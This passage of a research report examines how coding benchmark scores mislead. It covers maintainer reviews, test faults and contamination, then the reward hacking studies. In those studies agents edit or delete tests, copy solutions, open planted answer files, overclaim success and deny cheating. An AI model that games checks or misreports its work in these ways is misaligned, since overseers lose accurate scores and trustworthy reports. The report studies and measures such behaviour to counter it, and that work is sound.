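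The baseline also comes from a small sample of 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. That uncertainty alone could put the gap anywhere between 16 and 30 points, and METR's published margin of error does not include it. Even a 16-point gap would be large for a benchmark on which companies advertise gains of two or three points.

#### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests mainly because they didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or were badly written (for example, long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions). Functional faults that the tests missed are detector error, while poor code quality is a proxy gap, because SWE-bench's tests were never meant to measure it. A more thorough test suite would therefore catch only some of the patches that maintainers reject.

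The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches also had functional faults that the tests missed. The maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from the next model, Claude Opus 4, although many of its failures involved only code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

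In case the maintainers were too strict, METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores by this standard were still only about half their test scores.

METR assumed that any patch that failed the tests deserved to fail. To check this, maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR didn't choose these patches at random, and the sample is so small that the true rate could be close to 20%.

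#### Limits of the study

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The review also differed from normal practice in ways that could help or hurt the models. Maintainers didn't have the automatic checks that normally run alongside a review, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI patches.

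The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference may reflect that reviewer's strictness rather than the project's standards.

METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the size of the gap for today's much stronger models is unknown.

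### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

While METR mostly looked for undeserved passes, OpenAI looked for undeserved failures. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

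In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the issue didn't specify. In one task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. If a model solves the problem but gives its function a different name, the tests crash before checking anything.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the benchmark's task description covers only one. Models often fix that one correctly, then fail the tests for the other two.

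Faults like these limit how high a score can go. The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If those 82 were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best model at the time.

This is consistent with METR's finding that the tests wrongly rejected a patch on only one issue in 27. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests would be most common. METR's sample also included patches by weaker models, which more often failed because the code was wrong.

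### Contamination

Some models did better on the faulty tasks than they should have. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen its tasks or solutions in training. This is hard to avoid with SWE-bench, because its tasks come from projects whose code and release notes are public, and developers train models on public code. To see how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three models reproduced solutions or exact details of some tasks. Gemini recited one task's description and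 fix when given only the task's identifier.

These answers prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. But the models may have guessed well on some of the 31.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites an earlier attempt to measure the effect. On two older benchmarks, Riddell, Ni and Cohan found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most like their training data and on those least like it. Problems that resemble common code may also be easier, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

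Contamination creates a proxy gap rather than a detector error. A patch that a model recites from memory may be correct, in which case the tests should pass it. The count is accurate, but it partly measures memory, when people want to know how the model will do on code it hasn't seen. New tasks can close this gap, at least for a while, but better tests can't. LiveCodeBench, for example, dates its problems so that evaluators can use only those published after a model's training.

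The two problems interact, because overly strict tests give contaminated models an extra advantage. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that rejects equally good patches from other models. Contamination then raises the detector's recall for that model alone, which is policy influence even if the developer was only trying to collect as much public code as possible.

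### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and had shown much less contamination. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

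An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true number may be higher.

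OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds, which don't all push the score the same way.

| Fault | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct patches fail because they differ in details that the prompt didn't specify | Lowers it |
| Underspecified prompt | Correct patches fail because the tests check a requirement nobody could reasonably infer | Lowers it |
| Misleading prompt | Patches that follow the prompt fail because the tests require something else | Lowers it |
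| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete patches pass because the tests check only part of the feature | Raises it |

For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common label was low coverage. That leaves about 24.7% of tasks with faults that mainly lower the score. If all of those were impossible, no model could score much above 75%, yet the best model reached 80.3%. So models must be passing some of them, by guessing what the tests require or by remembering or finding the original fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

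The same tests graded the models at the beginning and the end, so faulty tests can't explain most of the 57-point rise. The models must have become better at programming, remembering answers or finding them, and the score alone can't show how much each improvement contributed.

To reduce false negatives from overly strict tests, SWE-Bench Pro's makers added a "requirements" section to each prompt, with information about how the original fix worked. An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that these sections often include details that no test checks. A model can ignore those requirements and still pass, which creates new false positives.

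#### A score for the sound tasks

OpenAI has not published its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra points out, so outsiders can't recalculate scores without the broken tasks. Doing so could reveal differences between models with the same overall score. Suppose 30% of tasks are broken and two models both score 77%. One passes 90% of the sound tasks and 47% of the broken ones, while the other passes 80% and 70%. The first is better at programming, and the second model's success on broken tasks suggests that they may have been in its training data.

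Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail, with a separate score for the cleaner tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorization to the SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic included a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies also reported results on internal benchmarks that nobody outside can check. For instance, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE" benchmark but didn't describe how it had chosen or vetted the tasks.

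### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a model's work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 repositories. The repositories' maintainers wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each.

Every task has a list of criteria. Some are "blockers", faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The others cover qualities such as readability and contribute to a weighted score. The grader combines several methods:

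- It runs ordinary tests, along with the project's build and style checks.
- It runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes there hasn't detected the bug.
- It limits which files the patch may change and how many lines.
- A language model adapts the tests to the names and wording in the patch, so that a correct solution with a different function name can pass.
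- A language model judges code quality against written instructions.

The authors also tested their own criteria by submitting lazy or deliberately wrong solutions to find false positives, and valid but unusual ones to find false negatives.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blockers. The table compares scores on the two most recent versions.

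| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison accompanying Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This score is different from the share of its patches that maintainers would merge. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for quality, so the share of patches that clear every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. If those patches earn 80% of the available points on average, the share is about 61%.

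#### What the grader can get wrong

A language model that adapts the grader's tests to each patch may loosen a test until a wrong patch passes, or fail a correct patch over a harmless difference. A language model that judges quality may give higher scores for a style that the maintainer doesn't care about.

The criteria also turn one maintainer's preferences into rules. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the task is to create a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the code. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocker. The maintainer had a good reason, because if somebody later changed where the function sends its output, the first line would be separated from the rest. Another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked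 for a tidier version later. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so such disagreement is common.

Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the code implies but the prompt doesn't state. If the same bug occurs in two places and the prompt mentions only one, the model should fix both. This is realistic, but it comes close to a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, where tests enforced unstated requirements. The difference is whether a good programmer could have inferred the requirement, and somebody has to decide that for every task.

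Terminal-Bench 4.0 avoids the problem by stating its requirements in full. One of its prompts describes the hidden tests, including the requirement that the new code run at least 5,000 times faster than the old. This detail makes success less open to dispute, but such tasks don't test how a model handles a short, informal request.

Most of the evidence for the grader's accuracy comes from Cognition. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement, but describe it in one place as a lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's and in another as fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. These are different claims, because stricter blockers could reduce false positives while rejecting more good patches. A blind review like METR's would be a better test if the reviewers hadn't written the criteria and saw both passing and failing patches.

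Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro. The repositories are public, so a model may still have memorized how a project solved a problem. Memorization should help less than on SWE-bench, because the reference solution differs from the project's own in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0.

Cognition also sells models that it ranks on its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's score of 50.0% on version 1.1, and a month and a half later SWE-2 scored less than half that on version 2.0. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, whose score fell by about as much. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 points on the new one, so the benefit of the extra training carried over. This is good evidence that SWE-2's score did not drop because the model was tuned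 to the old tasks.

Independent scores would still be more convincing. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists results for the earlier version, but they come from Cognition's leaderboard. Epoch AI may eventually provide an independent check, since it has started an initiative to audit benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

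## Coding agents that make tests pass without doing the task

Coding agents are AI models that can run commands and edit files, so they can make tests pass without doing the task. An agent may alter the tests or the code that calculates the score. It may search the project's history or the internet for an existing solution. It may also write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, but fails on other inputs. Researchers call all of these behaviours reward hacking.

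A false pass is detector error if the agent tried to fix the problem and left the tests alone, but the tests were too weak to catch its mistake. If the agent edits a failing test or tailors its code to the test's examples, its own actions have raised the false-positive rate, which is policy influence. Copying a solution is closer to contamination, except that the agent finds the answer during the evaluation instead of remembering it from training. The copied code may well be correct, but the pass is no longer evidence that the agent could have written it.

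### METR's findings of June 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI's o3 on HCAST and RE-Bench, two collections of programming and AI research tasks. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of HCAST runs. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%, and o3 did it in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests the rate is higher on RE-Bench because the model can see the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also be harder.

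These figures are probably too low. METR inspected unusually high scores on RE-Bench by hand, and on HCAST it had another model flag suspicious runs for people to review. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, they agreed on two cases, but each missed at least one that the other found.

METR asked o3 whether one of its plans for exploiting the scoring code matched what the user intended, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its shortcut was fine. People who did the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who did anything similar, although people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

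### Tasks that no honest patch can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured this without having to judge each run. They altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. For example, if a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test might require 3. In a second version, they added a check that contradicted an existing one. They instructed agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so any pass means the agent took a shortcut.

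Of the altered tasks, 349 came from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with the same kind of change. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%.

On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the shortcuts by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

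A shortcut affects the pass rate only if it works, so an agent that tries one and fails looks honest. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) looked at attempts instead, using unseen problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answers, for instance by searching the project's history or looking elsewhere on the computer for a newer copy of the code.

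### Rates in 2026

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, took 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through typed commands, and added a folder that agents could find, containing the reference solution and the tests. Software logged every time an agent opened these files. When agents were not warned against shortcuts, Kimi K3 opened them on 22.7% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 30.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol on 34.5%, GLM-5.2 on 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 47.7%. The software would not have recorded other kinds of shortcut.

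*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven agents on machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, such as test data that overlapped with the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated most often, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 least often, at 20.8%. Only two agents had rates below 50%.

Some newer models cheat much less often on ordinary agent tasks, not all of which involve coding. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. The ranges are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but not wide enough to explain a gap between 4% and 50%.

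Severe cases seem uncommon in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously oversold their success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the tests had been converted. Most users don't leave the answers in a nearby folder or set impossible tasks, so a lower rate is to be expected.

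#### Public leaderboards

Reward hacking can also inflate published scores. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) shows that a patch could pass almost all of SWE-bench's tasks without solving them, because the benchmark relies on test results from an environment that the patch can change. The software vendor Superconductor found signs of copying in 20 of 30 pieces of work by Grok 4.5.

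Sometimes the developer is to blame instead of the model. The Terminal-Bench team removed OpenBlock's agent OB-1 from its leaderboard because the company had stored encrypted solutions inside it. The team also removed QuantFlow's agent Pilot, which came with the tests for every task. QuantFlow called this an accident. ForgeCode's agent had fetched solutions from the internet during several runs, so the team changed those scores to zero. Better-behaved models would not have prevented the first two cases, because it was the companies that influenced the count.

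### When the shortcut was a reasonable reading

These rates depend on what the researchers count as cheating. Roth and colleagues count any access to the planted files. *BAITBENCH* instructed its judges not to count reading the test answers as cheating if the submitted solution didn't rely on them. The same behaviour could therefore raise the rate in one study and not in the other.

Roth and colleagues write that a note in the planted folder tells agents not to explore it, but the note they print only explains what the files are for. A programmer who found such files at work might reasonably read them. In one run that included no warning, Claude Opus 5 read them, told the user in its final report and offered to redo the task without them, which is hard to call dishonest.

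The wording of the instructions also matters in *ImpossibleBench*. The loosest version told agents both to follow the written task and to pass all the tests, which nobody could do honestly. Even under the strict wording, a shortcut could be a misunderstanding. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 justified code that matched the altered test by saying it would keep older programs working. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a mistake.

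In Vaid's (2026) experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, teams of agents learnt that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before agents could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Some of them may have taken this rule as permission to cheat.

Ambiguity can't explain every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the planted files on 16.3% of tasks despite a direct instruction not to read the folder containing them. Under the same instruction, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could still run the files because the rule only mentioned reading. o3 wrote that its own plan went against the user's intention.

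A copied answer inflates a benchmark score whether or not the agent understood what the user wanted. The agent's understanding matters more for choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but are less likely to stop an agent that already understands what the user wants.

### Why the rate varies

Roth and colleagues found more reward hacking on harder tasks, and Gui found that attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. But Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks. The difference probably comes from how much work the shortcut takes. When the answer is in a nearby folder, opening it is equally easy for every task and saves the most effort on the hard ones. An agent usually has to understand the code before it can get past a contradictory test, which is easier in a simple task.

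When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but the cheating rate on the contradictory ones also rose, from 33% to 38%.

Seeing another agent cheat has a much larger effect. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated too. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

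METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, so models presumably learn to take shortcuts in training, where developers often reward them for passing tests. If an agent in training solves a hard problem honestly in 2% of attempts and passes by a shortcut in 1%, and both earn the same reward, then a third of the rewarded attempts are shortcuts. On an easy problem that it solves honestly in 60% of attempts, the same 1% would make up less than 2% of rewarded attempts. Training on hard problems with weak tests would therefore reinforce shortcuts the most.

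Gui also argues that models learnt during training to search for answers, because some environments leaked them. The pattern of attempts fits this explanation, but comparing finished models can't prove it. Training two copies of the same model, one with the leaks and one without, would test it directly.

### Do stronger models do it more?

In 2025, stronger models seemed more likely to cheat. Zhong and colleagues found that their cheating rates were generally higher, and GPT-5, which performed best on the ordinary tasks, had one of the highest. But the measure counts only successful shortcuts, and a stronger model is also better at making a shortcut work. Among Anthropic's models, the newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

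The evidence from 2026 conflicts. Roth and colleagues ran four newer models on 100 impossible tasks, and each cheated on 78% to 100% of them. They don't say which instructions they gave the models, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. On another benchmark, EvilGenie, the same four models cheated at most 2% of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted files and least often on the impossible tasks.

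In Gray Swan's results, newer models from the same company seem to cheat less. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Greater ability evidently doesn't have to increase cheating, but it doesn't prevent it either, and how a company trains its models seems to matter more.

### Remedies

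#### Hiding or protecting the tests

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the ordinary tasks because they could no longer check their work. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on the ordinary tasks. This worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but it didn't stop models from writing code to fit the tests they could read.

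Removing answers from the environment has a similarly narrow effect. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer removed leaked project history from the benchmarks it used. A judging model and human reviewers then found no significant reward hacking in runs by the developer's models. But the judge looked only for specific, known strategies, so the result doesn't rule out other strategies.

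#### Clearer instructions

Stricter instructions reduce cheating much more on some tasks than on others. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. It made no significant difference to honest performance. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, it cut GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

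METR had even less success discouraging o3 from cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of METR's figures, which come from 20 runs per wording on one task. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions and in 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The difference of three runs could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the request helped.

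Roth and colleagues tried four warnings, each more specific than the last. The table shows the share of tasks on which each agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid exploiting an information leak | Don't open solution or test files | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
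| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For every model except Gemini, a general warning roughly halved the rate at which agents opened leaked files, and a warning that named the kind of file nearly eliminated the behaviour. The general warning is the more realistic test, because someone who knew exactly which files had leaked would remove them. With that warning, agents still opened the files on at least 11.8% of tasks.

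A specific ban can also push agents towards shortcuts it doesn't cover. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test environment.

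#### Permission to stop

Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a task and ask for human help if they found an error in it. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small drop in honest performance. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. For GPT-5 and o3, stricter wording reduced cheating much less on the same tasks, which suggests that they often cheated because they had no other way to finish.

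This remedy suits impossible tasks, and OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found many that were nearly impossible. It is less likely to help when a task is only difficult and the agent has access to the answer, because the agent has no error to report.

#### Changes to training

METR warns that penalising a model when a monitor detects cheating during training may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and cites research in which this happened. It suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring code and fixing those instead of penalising the model. This is slower, but it doesn't reward the model for hiding what it does.

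OpenAI reported in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as OpenAI's Sol model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those flags cover more than reward hacking, and OpenAI warns that the results are limited because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Gray Swan's low rates for OpenAI's newer models provide outside support, but neither source isolates the effect of a particular change in training.

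#### Reviewing the record

Reviewers can also read the log of what an agent did and cancel passes that it didn't earn. The Terminal-Bench team now requires a log for every passing run, has an AI judge check each one and lets submitters challenge the judge's decisions. Published logs also allow later corrections. According to NIST, the US standards agency, outsiders used SWE-bench's published logs to reassess its leaderboard after people discovered that agents could find fixes in the project history.

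AI judges miss much of the cheating on complex tasks. Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as judges on runs known to contain cheating. The judges caught 86% to 89% of it on the short LiveCodeBench tasks, but on the more complex SWE-bench tasks Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Asking the agent whether it cheated is also unreliable. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

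Even a correct rejection may come too late if other agents have already seen the shortcut. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. It is probably safer to keep a submission out of the agents' shared record until somebody has reviewed it.

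## Correcting a count with a hand-checked sample

Reading the log of every coding run or inspecting every salmon would take too long, but people can check a small sample by hand and use the errors they find to correct the detector's total. This works only if the detector makes the same kinds of errors at about the same rate in the sample as in the rest of the data, and optimizing a policy on the count tends to break that condition.

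### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

Anyone who knows the count *C*, the opportunities *M*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f* can solve the count formula for the true events *N*:

$$C = rN + f(M - N) = fM + (r - f)N \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{C - fM}{r - f}$$

The term *fM* is the count the detector would produce if there were no true events, and each true event adds *r* − *f* to that count.

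Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimate, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. Machine learning researchers call it adjusted classify-and-count. According to *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016), people have used it since at least the 1960s.

The table applies it to the example from the start of the report, where *r* was 0.9, *f* was 0.02 and there were always 100 true events.

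| What changed | *M* | *C* | Estimate with the old *r* and *f* | Estimate with the new *r* and *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 108 | 100 | 100 |
| Opportunities doubled | 2,000 | 128 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall fell to 0.5 | 1,000 | 68 | 55 | 100 |
| Policy raised *f* to 0.10 | 1,000 | 180 | 182 | 100 |

The old error rates still work when the number of opportunities changes, and they would also work if true events became more or less common. They fail when *r* or *f* changes, and in both of those rows the "corrected" figure is further from 100 than the raw count. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the method works under "prior probability shift", where the share of true events changes but events and non-events each look the same as before.

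The error rates used in the correction come from a labelled sample, and if that sample is small, the corrected estimate is very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues correct a count from an East African study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had found that the test's recall was 94.1% and its false-positive rate was 3.1%, so about seven of the 225 would have tested positive even if nobody had HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to almost 10%. About 80% of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, which the validation study had measured on only 32 people without HIV. Validating the test on more people without HIV would have reduced the uncertainty far more than testing more participants.

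With even fewer labels, the corrected rate can be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue of films, the labelled sample contained only three titles that didn't exist, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

An impossible corrected count is at least a warning that the correction may be wrong. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) also suggests repeating the correction with a different detector and its own error rates. If the two corrected counts differ by more than chance would explain, at least one set of error rates is probably out of date. Agreement is less informative, because two detectors can have the same weakness.

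### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't need *r* or *f*. For a count, it works like this:

1. Run the detector on all *M* opportunities and record its count *C*.
2. Pick *n* of the opportunities at random and have a person label them.
3. For each one, subtract the detector's answer from the person's. The difference *d* is +1 for a missed event, −1 for a false positive and 0 if they agree.
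4. Average the differences, multiply by *M* and add the result to *C*.

If *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, the corrected count and its 95% interval are

$$\hat{N} = C + M\bar{d} \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{M s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This interval is for a count of these particular opportunities. If they are a sample from a larger set, the formula needs another term for the uncertainty from that sampling.

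Suppose there are 100,000 opportunities and 10,000 true events, and a person labels 1,000 opportunities. For simplicity, suppose also that the sample reproduces the detector's error rates exactly. With the original detector, *C* is 10,800. The sample contains 10 missed events and 18 false positives, so the average difference is −0.008. Multiplying this by 100,000 gives a correction of −800, which reduces the count to 10,000. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.167, which gives an interval of about ±1,040.

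The next table compares this with what happens after a policy has raised the false-positive rate to 0.10, with a new sample of 1,000.

| | Original detector | After *f* rises to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's count | 10,800 | 18,000 |
| Missed events in sample | 10 | 10 |
| False positives in sample | 18 | 90 |
| Correction | −800 | −8,000 |
| Corrected count | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 95% interval | ±1,040 | ±1,900 |
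| Interval from the labels alone | ±1,860 | ±1,860 |
| Interval with the detector weighted | ±980 | ±1,450 |

Matching the original detector's ±1,040 without using the detector would take about 3,200 labels. After the policy has exploited the detector, the corrected count is still right because the new sample contains the new errors. But using the detector this way now gives a slightly wider interval than using the labels alone.

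*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the detector. In the example, the best weight is about 0.82 for the original detector and 0.49 for the exploited one. A useless detector would get a weight of zero, so the estimate would use only the hand labels.

The number of labels the method saves on real data varies. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labelled images with the method, and 449 without it, to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms. Showing that part of the Amazon had been deforested took 21 labels instead of 35. In every one of the several other problems they tried, the interval calculated by treating the machine's predictions as correct missed the true value.

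### Letting the detector choose what to check

In a large collection of images, most contain nothing of interest, so random checking wastes a lot of labour. Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, use the detector to choose which images people check. An image's chance of selection is proportional to the detector's count for it. If *g* is the detector's count in an image, *h* the hand count and *G* the detector's total over the collection, the estimate from *n* checked images is

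$$\hat{N} = G \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_i}{g_i}$$

For example, if a detector finds 5,000 damaged buildings and the ratios of hand count to detector count in four checked images are 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the average ratio is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.6 × 5,000 = 3,000 buildings.

Perez and colleagues tested this on two collections that people had already checked in full. One contained about 20 years of radar data on roosting birds from 12 weather stations around the Great Lakes, and the other contained 113 satellite images of Palu, Indonesia, after the 2018 tsunami. The raw detector's totals were off by roughly 149% for the birds and 136% for damaged buildings. DISCount needed about a third as many samples as random checking to reduce the error to 20%.

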